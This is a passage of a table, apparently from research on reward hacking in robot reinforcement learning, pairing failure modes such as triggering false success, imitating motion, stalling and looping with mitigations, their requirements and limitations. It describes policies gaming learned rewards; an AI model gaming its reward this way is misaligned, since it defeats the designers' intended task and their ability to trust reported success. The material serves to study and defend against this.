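| Acting on the wrong object | Re-rendering in simulation, or a success classifier on a real robot | A simulator, or a few hundred labelled episodes | Re-rendering hides side effects, and a classifier covers one task |
| Over-optimisation | Stopping when true success peaks, then correcting the reward | Regular success tests and human comparisons | Stopping early keeps any exploit that has already grown |
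| Triggering a false success | Training on the missing failures, or a gated success detector | Simulated failures, or expert videos and a strong vision-language model | New kinds of failure, and successes that do not last |
| Imitating the motion | A gated success detector | Expert videos and a strong vision-language model | The dense reward can still dominate if success has too little weight |
| Stalling | Potential-based shaping added to a success reward | A reliable success signal | Errors in the success signal |
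| Going in loops | Paying the change in a stored score for each state, including losses | One score per state | Errors in the score can still slow learning |
| A fault that the designer cannot identify | Human comparisons with a reference policy | Repeated training and comparisons | Untested with real people or robots |
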